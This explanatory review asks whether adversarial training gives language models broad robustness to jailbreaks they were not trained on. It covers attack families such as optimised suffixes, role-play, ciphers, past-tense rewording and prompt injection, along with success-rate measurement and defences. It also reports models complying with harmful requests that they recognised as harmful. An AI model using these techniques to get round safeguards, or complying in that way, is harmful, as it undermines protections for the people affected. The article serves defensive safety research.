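# Can adversarial training make language models robust to attacks they were not trained on?

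## What adversarial training is and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, then train it to handle them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too faint for a person to notice. They later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

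Developers train language models to decline requests for help with weapons, fraud and other harms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help anyway. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so it matters whether training on some of them protects against the rest. A model has broad robustness if it resists kinds of attack that were absent from its training, without refusing more harmless requests. If it resists only the attacks in its training set and their close variants, its robustness is pattern-specific. Researchers disagree about which kind of robustness current methods produce, partly because they use "unseen" for different tests.

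### How a model learns to refuse, and why rewording works

A language model is first trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Nothing at this stage trains it to refuse requests. Developers then pair harmful requests with refusals and fine-tune the model on them, adjusting its internal numbers until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, people or another model rate them, and the updates make well-rated answers more probable.

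All of this makes harmful answers less likely but does not delete what the model learned about chemistry or malware, and the model may still sometimes answer even plainly worded harmful requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small chat model from Meta. When they made each request once, the model gave no harmful answers that their judge model counted as specific and convincing. After they repeated each request 100 times in the same wording, half of the requests had produced such an answer at least once (the share was nearer 42% in an informal manual check).

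The shift is weaker for reworded requests. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may withstand an elaborate machine-optimised attack but answer the same request when it is put in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They attribute this to safety datasets being only a small sample of the enormous space of possible sentences. A past-tense question is an ordinary sentence that lies just outside that sample.

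### The min-max objective

Adversarial training replaces the fixed sample with a search for the worst input. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard objective, which comes from the work on images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

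In this formula, $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right output for it, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such pairs. The attacker may make any change $\delta$ to the input from the set $T(x)$. The model is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change to each input, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the dataset. The outer minimum means that training aims to find parameters that make this average as small as possible.

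For a chat model the attacker is after a particular harmful answer, and any old mistake will not do. Each training example therefore has a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. The attack looks for the $\delta$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most likely, and the update then lowers

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

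averaged over examples. The first term pulls the model towards the refusal and the second pushes it away from the harmful answer. The third uses an ordinary conversation, with prompt $x_u$ and reply $y_u$, to keep the model useful. Without some such term, a model can score well by refusing every prompt it gets.

Each training step in this method starts with a harmful request paired with the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." The program turns each token of the request (a word or piece of a word) into its embedding, the list of numbers that represents that token inside the model. The attack then runs for ten iterations. In each one, the program works out which direction to move each number to make the harmful answer more probable, and moves it a small fixed amount in that direction. A cap $\epsilon$ limits how far any token's embedding can move in total. The cap is between 5% and 10% of the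 average size of an embedding, depending on the model. The program then uses the perturbed request to compute the three-part loss and adjusts $\theta$. At the next training step, it builds a new attack against the updated model.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against continuous attacks, which perturb the model's internal vectors of numbers instead of the words in the prompt, so no user could type them. They chose these attacks because searching for real text is slow. The earlier text-based method took about 128 times as much computation to produce one adversarial example, and 299 times as much for the full training run. They hoped that resistance to perturbed vectors would carry over to attacks written in words.

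Other researchers do train on attacked text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this with classifiers, models that only sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%.

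The objective also shows where protection can fail. The maximum covers only the changes in $T(x)$, and the average covers only the requests in $\mathcal{D}$. Rewording a request in the past tense changes its embeddings too much to fall within $T(x)$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains no past-tense requests either, training never includes one, however well it minimises the objective. Training minimises what Hu and colleagues call the empirical robust risk. A defender cares about the population robust risk, which is the same worst-case loss averaged over everything people might actually write.

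### The main families of attack

An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same method. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the method from the harm it serves, so any of its attacks can carry a request from any of eleven hazard categories.

Optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish, that a search program appends to a request and changes token by token until the model is likely to comply. The best-known program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's internals. People can write role-play and persuasion prompts by hand, for example by casting the model as a character in a story or appealing to authority. Translation and encoding put the request into a rare language or a cipher. In automated iterative rewriting, a second language model revises the prompt based on the target's replies until the target complies;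 PAIR is the usual example. Multi-turn steering spreads the request over a conversation in which each step looks harmless. Repeated sampling submits the same request many times, sometimes with random changes to spelling or word order, until the model complies.

The borders between attack families are partly a matter of convention. *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts jailbreaks into seven types by their dominant mechanism and puts DeepInception, an attack built on nested fiction, under multi-turn attacks. Nguyen and colleagues run the same attack as a single science-fiction prompt. A defence trained on role-play and tested on DeepInception would therefore face a new family by *SoK*'s classification, but arguably a familiar one given how Nguyen and colleagues run the attack.

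Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although the same models are vulnerable to both. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection, text makes the model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. That text is often inside a web page or file that the user asked the model to read. In this indirect form, the user is the victim and, as Howe and colleagues note, may not know about the attack. The planted instruction may look harmless, such as an instruction to forward a message, so a model that refused every harmful request could still obey it. To resist the attack, the model has to judge whose instructions to follow.

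### A ladder of unseen attacks

"Unseen" can mean at least five things, in rough order of difficulty:

1. A new request under a known attack. Training used a role-play template with some harmful requests, and the test uses the template with others.
2. A stronger attack from a known family, with more search steps, more attempts or a more capable attacking model.
3. A new family. Researchers keep the whole family out of training and use it only for testing, which makes it a held-out family.
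4. A new domain, meaning a field of harm or a kind of task that training did not cover. A model trained on requests about fraud meets requests about pathogens, or a chat model starts reading web pages as an agent.
5. A new attacker who adapts. This person studies the finished defence and designs or tunes an attack against it, which is an adaptive attack.

The order is loose because family and domain can vary separately, so a defence could handle a new family but fail on a new domain, or the reverse. Still, each result in the following sections fits somewhere in this order, and success at a low level is weak evidence of success at a higher one.

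Howe and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers can lose their robustness when an attack string is moved to a different part of the prompt. After training on GCG suffixes, their classifiers resisted a stronger run of GCG. They also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that uses a different search method but also appends a suffix, which puts it somewhere between the second and third rungs. The researchers then kept the search method the same and changed the string's position. When the string was placed 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness and small models kept less. When it was placed at the front, the robustness did not transfer at any model size.

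Splitting one pool of prompts at random is a poor test of robustness to a new family of attacks, because near-copies of the test prompts remain in the training half. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that flag malicious prompts, trains on every dataset but one, tests on the one left out, and compares this with leaving out a whole category of attack. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports strong transfer to unseen attacks. Its method rescales selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. When fitted only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when human-written jailbreaks and GCG were added. The rate for the worst family could be much lower than the average, and the method also refused about 10% of the harmless requests in its over-refusal test.

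### What a success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this is normally the share of harmful requests for which at least one permitted attempt worked, rather than the share of all attempts that worked. The rate therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 392.

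The figure of 392 comes from a comparison in an earlier study, which reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for GCG. There were 392 responses per request to choose from for the new attack, but only one for GCG.

Measured success rates also depend on what counts as success. The crudest rule counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrases. By that rule, translating requests into rare languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Using a judge model to check for useful content reduced the count to 4. When the experimenters read one model's final responses, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

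Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score to catch such cases. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

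where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does compliant nonsense with the lowest marks for both qualities. A response rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. Studies that need a yes-or-no verdict often count anything above 0.5 as a success.

The StrongREJECT score agrees fairly well with human judgments. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. StrongREJECT came second on both, matching the human labels on 89.5% and 93.0% of responses. However, a judge's errors can differ between models and distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge overcounts successes on one model and undercounts them on the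 other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

### Averages and worst cases

In an invented example, a company tests a model on 100 harmful requests under each of five attack families, before and after adversarial training.

| Family | Requests broken before | Requests broken after |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 55 | 3 |
| Role-play | 55 | 5 |
| Translation | 55 | 2 |
| Iterative rewriting | 55 | 4 |
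| Multi-turn steering | 80 | 76 |
| Average | 60 | 18 |

The average success rate has dropped by more than two thirds, but attackers do not pick a family at random. An attacker who uses only multi-turn steering still succeeds on 76 of 100 requests. One who tries all five families succeeds on between 76 and 90, depending on how many of the other families' 14 successes are on requests that multi-turn steering also breaks. The share of requests that at least one attack breaks is the worst-case success rate.

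A real defence can have a low average attack success rate and still have a high worst-case rate. Hu and colleagues tested MixAT, which trains on continuous and text attacks together, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Four attacks each succeeded on between 1% and 4% of requests. The fifth, which uses a different kind of language model to fill in prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer, succeeded on 77%. Compared with the original model, the average over the five attacks fell from 60% to about 17%, but the worst-case rate fell only from 100% to 77%.

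The choice of family can even reverse the ranking of two defences. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard let through 3% of attempts by a genetic search, which breeds prompts by mutation and selection, and about 19% by an attack that a language model drove. A system prompt that primed the model to refuse gave way to 75% of the genetic attempts and 7% of the others. (The genetic search also had a far bigger budget, a median of 720 candidates per request against 24, so the two columns are not a fair contest between attacks.)

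Different settings of the same attack can also succeed on different requests. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried 36 settings of one cipher attack on Llama 3.1-8B. The average setting worked on under 3% of requests and the best on 17%, but for 43% of requests, at least one setting worked. Even a worst-case figure covers only the attacks that were tested.

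### A comparison from immunology

Immunologists have a version of this problem and can measure it better. An antibody neutralizes a virus by binding to part of it, which prevents it from infecting cells. Some antibodies work against only one strain, and a single escape mutation in the virus is enough to stop them from working. A broadly neutralizing antibody blocks many strains, usually because it binds to a part of the virus that changes little. Such antibodies develop through affinity maturation, repeated rounds of mutation and selection that make antibodies bind more tightly, and laboratories can measure their breadth directly by testing them against a large panel of strains. In a jailbreak, the obvious candidate for the unchanging part is the harmful aim, since an attacker can alter the language, the story and the number of turns but gains nothing by giving up the aim.

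## The view that models learn to refuse known patterns

On this view, current training makes a model robust only to attacks similar to those it was trained on. Refusal training does carry over to many rewordings that were absent from the data, so supporters do not have to claim that models memorise sentences. They claim that an attacker who tries requests slightly less like the training data will find some that the model understands but has not learned to refuse.

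### Two ways for safety training to fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two failure modes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Later work starts from this account.

A chat model has competing objectives because developers train it to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack asks the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. Instruction training rewards the model for obeying harmless requests about wording, and a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening. The attack worked for 7 of 32 harmful requests on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It worked for 2 when the opening was a neutral greeting, so the content of the opening matters, as expected under this explanation.

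Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can learn from web pages to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, even if its safety data contains no encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly read Base64, and 91% of its responses to encoded requests were off topic or confused. GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. Because the more capable model had a weakness that the less capable one lacked, Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

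Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model, fit the pattern view especially well. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack failed on it, including one that worked for 75% of the requests on GPT-4. The model also refused a harmless control request with the same role-play framing, which suggests that it was reacting to the framing. Yet one combination of simple tricks worked for 84% of the requests, and at least one of the 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests.

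Combining attack techniques makes defense much harder. On GPT-4, three techniques that separately worked for 22%, 25% and 34% of requests worked for 56% when combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this by hypothesizing that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about causes is indirect, because they had no access to these models' training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes a hypothesis. Broader safety data could reduce one of them, mismatched generalization, but would not remove the other, the conflict between helpfulness and safety, because that conflict is part of the training objective.

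### Changing only the tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a much smaller change to the input than a cipher. They took 100 harmful requests from ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one 20 times as a question about how people did the thing in the past. They counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the 20 answers harmful. They then repeated the experiment in the future tense. The table gives the share of the 100 requests for which each attack worked.

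| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

A single past-tense attempt worked for 57% of requests to GPT-4o, so the number of attempts does not explain the jump. The choice of judge matters more. With Llama-3 70B judging, the success rate of past-tense requests was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

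As scored by the same judge, GCG suffixes optimised on another model worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions worked for 47% on the older model and 65% on the newer one. GCG was the better-known attack, so resistance changed as one would expect if developers patch the attacks they know about.

The study's most direct test of adversarial training is R2D2, a version of the open model Zephyr that its developers trained against GCG. R2D2 failed on 98 of 100 requests when they were phrased as past-tense questions, which are nothing like GCG's gibberish suffixes. The model was already weak, answering 23 of the requests when asked directly, and the study doesn't include Zephyr without the adversarial training for comparison. Still, with a failure rate of 98%, little protection, if any, can have carried over.

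Why does the future tense work less well? Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations. The safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, which would fit the pattern view. Or models may treat questions about history as more innocent, which many of them are. The results for o1-mini and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, lend some support to the second explanation. Summaries of their reasoning often acknowledged that a request might be harmful, then went ahead because it concerned the past. In such cases the model had noticed the harm and misjudged what to do about it. (Many of these answers were also too generic to be of much use to an attacker.)

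The attack worked nearly every time on requests about hacking and fraud, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that the last three kinds of request contain more words that mark them as harmful. Here again, the models seem to be sensitive to surface features.

They also tried to repair the weakness. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They diluted the refusals with different amounts of ordinary conversation:

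| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Refusal of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to teach the model to refuse past-tense requests, but training also caused over-refusal, by an amount that depended on the mix of training data. The test requests were new but used the same tense as the training data, so the model succeeded only at the easiest level of generalization.

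Earlier studies found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, although a translated request shares hardly any words with the original. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the view, in which the known patterns are particular wordings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model internally represents the same idea similarly in two languages but has to represent two tenses differently. If so, what counts as a "known pattern" depends on the model's internal representations, and the wording alone is a poor guide to it.

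### How later models fare

All of these models are now old. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 60 harmful requests set in West Africa. They wrote each request in English and in Hausa, and ran each version once. Across both languages, the three models gave harmful answers to 60.0% of direct requests in the present tense, 84.4% of past-tense versions and 42.8% of future-tense versions. In English, the rate for GPT-5.1 rose from 38% in the present tense to 83% in the past tense.

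The levels are hard to compare with those of 2024. Many of the requests concern milder harms, such as cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, and a baseline of 60% means that the models often did not treat them as requests to refuse. A question about how students cheated five years ago is also easy to answer harmlessly, although the automated judge applied a strict standard. The difference between tenses is more informative than the levels, and it has the same direction as before. Switching to Hausa had no consistent effect, making GPT-5.1 less safe and Claude Opus 4.5 safer.

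*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports results by attack family for still newer models, though none on tense. It counts an attempt as successful if at least four of five judges rule the answer harmful. The strongest attack was a tree search, which uses the target's replies to decide which prompts to develop further. It succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. Fixed templates were the least successful attack on the two models they were tested on. Models that had learned to refuse known patterns would produce this ranking, but so would models with a general ability to resist attacks, because a search that adapts to replies is a stronger attack than a fixed template.

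The figures for one-shot persuasion are harder to explain by a general ability. Persuasion succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1, two versions of one model. The success rate rose about eighteenfold for persuasion but less than doubled for tree search.

### Two results from image classification

The view has some theoretical support from a simpler setting. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning robust classification can take far more examples than learning ordinary classification.

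In their main model, each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a list $x$ of $d$ numbers. $x$ equals $y\theta^*$ plus random noise, where $\theta^*$ is a hidden vector whose entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation $\sigma$, a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner has to predict $y$ from $x$, and an attacker may shift every entry of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$.

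Without an attacker, one labelled example is enough. The learner sets $w=yx$ and classifies a new example by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Each entry of $w$ is mostly noise, but the faint agreement with $\theta^*$ adds up over $d$ entries to a signal of about $d$. The attacker can make use of the noise, however. Pushing every entry of $x$ in the direction that hurts lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of the entries of $w$. If the learner averages $n$ examples, a typical entry has size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for as long as noise dominates, so the attacker can remove about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. This stays below the signal only if

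$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

up to constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning algorithm can do much better. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and 10,000 entries, the requirement grows by a factor of around 100.

Their experiments agree with the theory. Under attack, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified its training images correctly but only 47% of new images. The gap disappears for some kinds of data, though. If every entry of $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can round each entry to the nearer value, which undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough again.

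The theorem does not directly apply to held-out families of attacks on language models. Its proof assumes two overlapping clouds of points, an attacker limited to small shifts, and test examples from the same source as the training examples. A past-tense or encoded request can lie outside both the permitted shifts and the training data. The theorem still suggests that a dataset large enough to teach a model to refuse ordinary requests may be much too small to teach it to refuse under attack. The implied remedy is more data, which is also the hope behind distributional adversarial training.

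Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model can resist several kinds of attack at once. They analysed a task in which an input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak ones, which each lean slightly towards it. One attacker makes a tiny change to every feature. A classifier that relies on the strong feature survives this, but one that adds up the weak features does not. Another attacker makes a large change to a single feature, and now the classifier that adds up the weak features survives and the other fails. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier escapes the dilemma. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are its error rates against the two attackers, then

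$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}$$

which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

Results were better on real images. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several attack types usually made only 5–10% more errors than networks trained against each type alone. The worst result was on handwritten digits with three types of noise, where accuracy under attack was only 52%. Training had partly hidden the gradients, the slopes that many attacks follow to find a damaging change, so the network looked robust until the researchers used attacks that don't need gradients. They also found that combining noise with a slight rotation could fool a network more often than either alone, much as combined jailbreaks worked better against GPT-4.

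The impossibility proof assumes that every useful feature can be destroyed by one attacker or the other, which may not be true for language. A jailbreak has to keep its harmful aim, so a model that could recognise that aim in any form would not have to give up robustness to one attack to gain robustness to another. A model might well face that trade-off if it relied on suspicious words to detect some families of attack and odd formatting to detect others. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distributions are much simpler than real data, so their theorem shows that such trade-offs are possible but not how common they are in language models.

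### Five attack families on seven small models

If models learn patterns family by family, their resistance should be uneven. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared five families on seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They ran 50 prompts per family on every model, once each. Phi-4, one of the seven, then labelled all the responses, including its own. These are the shares that it labelled fully or partly harmful, over all seven models:

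| Family | Harmful or partly harmful |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 7.7% |
| Instruction override | 8.0% |
| Role-play | 14.0% |
| Hypothetical framing | 53.4% |
| Obfuscation (ciphers, altered spelling, other languages) | 62.3% |

The contrast is sharper within single models. Against Llama-3.2-3B, 2% of role-play prompts succeeded and 82% of hypothetical ones did. Against Phi-4, the largest of the seven, 6% of role-play prompts succeeded and 62% of obfuscated ones did. Role-play and override prompts are among the best-known jailbreaks, so developers have had good reason to train against them.

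The top two figures may be too high. The judge rated only 7.1% of responses to obfuscated prompts as fully harmful, and the rest of the 62.3% were partial answers with heavy caveats or missing detail. Nobody has validated the judge against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The comparison also doesn't show what the developers trained on. The pattern view predicts uneven resistance, but resistance could also be uneven because some attack families are harder to resist under any kind of training.

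### New requests under old attacks

The main evidence against this view comes from the *SoK* survey. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, using requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests from early 2024. Newer models did much better, possibly because their developers had trained them on HarmBench. To check, the researchers wrote new requests with minimal overlap and reran the attacks. The newer models' advantage was 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new requests. If the advantage had come from memorising the benchmark, it would have shrunk much more.

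Both figures are gaps in average attack success between an older pair of models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and a newer pair, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were the two most robust models in the study. The gap was smaller across all nine models that faced the fresh requests. On average, attacks succeeded about 48% of the time on the older models and 43% on the newer ones. Attacks on DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, both in the newer group, succeeded about 61% of the time, more often than on any of the older models. Some developers had clearly made progress, but newer models were not always more robust.

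Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the two older models on HarmBench to see whether exposure to the benchmark could reproduce the newer models' robustness. Average attack success on HarmBench fell by 27.9 points to 32.1%, still well above the newer pair's 19.8%. The reported drop on the fresh requests was 26.1 points, but this figure may be unreliable. The published success rates for the fine-tuned Qwen on fresh requests are identical, for all 13 attacks, to those for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench, which looks like a copying error. Mistral's average on the fresh requests fell from 55% to 37%.

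That drop is a problem for the strict pattern view if the fine-tuning data contained only plain requests paired with refusals, because the models would then have become more resistant to attacks they were not trained on. Xu and colleagues describe the data only as HarmBench, so it is unclear whether this was the case. They also give no over-refusal rate for the fine-tuned models, which may have become more likely to refuse all requests, including harmless ones.

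The models can't have memorised the requests in the fresh set, but they may have memorised the attacks. Most of the 13 attacks date from 2023 or 2024, so the newer models' developers could have trained against them. The uneven results for o1-mini fit this explanation. On HarmBench, a search for prompts that make the model begin by agreeing had worked for more than 90% of requests on each of the older models, but it never worked on o1-mini. Another attack, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking task such as writing code, worked on o1-mini for 68.5% of requests.

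## The view that the training distribution is too narrow

Supporters of this view agree that models fail on rewordings outside their training data, but they blame the data rather than the method. They argue that training generalizes as far as its distribution does, meaning the range of prompts and how often each kind appears. On this view, a model fails on past-tense questions because its training set contained too few of them. If they are right, a training set with better coverage should make models resist even attacks it doesn't include.

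Xhonneux and colleagues found an odd gap in training coverage. The standard sets of harmful requests consist mostly of commands that begin with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". R2D2, which was trained against the GCG attack, refused a command to tell a story but told one when the request began with "Could you please". The same opening also got it to answer harmful requests. The researchers found this pattern in models they had trained themselves, too. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse commands because of their grammatical form, as one might expect if nearly every harmful example in its training was a command.

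Two studies from 2026 widened the training set and compared the result with a control. Hu and colleagues had a language model write new prompts to fit known harmful answers. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues trained a model to attack without examples to copy.

### Coverage and search

Hu and colleagues argue that two separate errors keep the population robust risk high. The training set may leave out whole kinds of prompt (poor coverage), or the training attack may miss the most damaging change to a prompt in the set (poor search). Better search does not make up for missing coverage, which is why past-tense questions can succeed as attacks. Hu and colleagues think earlier methods concentrated on search and neglected coverage.

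Hu and colleagues draw a matching distinction between data-specific and model-specific attack prompts. A data-specific prompt is natural text that tends to come before a harmful answer. It should work on many models because most models learn from similar text. A model-specific prompt, such as a GCG suffix, exploits a quirk in one model. Hu and colleagues built attacks against Llama3-8B and tried them on five other models. Prompts from their natural-text method worked on those models far more often than GCG suffixes or random respellings did.

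Sharing pretraining data seems to make two models' weaknesses only slightly more alike, judging by *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained small models on 25 datasets, with three separate runs per dataset, then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. They measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run had almost identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data.

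So a large part of a model's weakness is common to models whatever their data, which suits the idea of widely shared bad prompts. But another part differs between runs even when the data is the same, and no sample of natural text could anticipate it. A defender still has to search for the weaknesses of the particular model. (The dataset mattered more for how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation. The largest models had only a billion parameters.)

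### From a harmful answer back to its prompts

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it has no direct way to work back from an answer to the prompts that might have led to it. A diffusion language model can do this. Hu and colleagues used one called LLaDA, which comes from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). Its developers hid a random share of the tokens in each training text and trained the model to predict them. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), such a model uses the entire sequence when it predicts, so the words after a gap help to fill it as much as the words before.

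The model is given an answer with the prompt left blank, and it generates a prompt to fill the space. If the answer is the start of a lentil soup recipe, the model might fill in a request for dinner ideas, a question about using up lentils or a conversation between two cooks.

Hu and colleagues did this with harmful answers. They took requests from the training portion of HarmBench and paired each with the kind of answer a compliant model would give. LLaDA then generated 1,000 candidate prompts per request. They tried every candidate on the model they wanted to protect, scored the responses with StrongREJECT and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each request, 1,600 in total.

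They then ran continuous adversarial training on these prompts. In the notation used earlier, with $\hat{y}$ for the harmful answer and $y$ for the refusal, distributional adversarial training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p^{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat{y})}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

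The expectation provides coverage by averaging over harmful answers drawn from the set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}$ and, for each answer, prompts $x$ drawn from the diffusion model's distribution $p^{\text{diff}}$. The maximum over $\delta$ is the search for an attack, as in ordinary continuous training. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model useful by penalizing differences between its next-word probabilities and the original model's on ordinary conversations. Hu and colleagues removed the cap on the size of $\delta$ and limited the attack only by its number of steps.

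### A bound and its assumption

Hu and colleagues also prove that, under one assumption, lowering the risk on diffusion prompts lowers the risk on natural ones. For a harmful answer $\hat{y}$, let $q(x\mid\hat{y})$ be the natural distribution of prompts that lead to it. The total variation distance between $q$ and $p^{\text{diff}}$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose that this distance, averaged over harmful answers, is at most $\varepsilon$, and that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Then

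$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ is the average worst-case loss on natural prompts and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average on diffusion prompts. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the cap on perturbations.) To turn one distribution into the other, one has to move a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some prompts to others, and each bit that moves can change the loss by at most $2M$.

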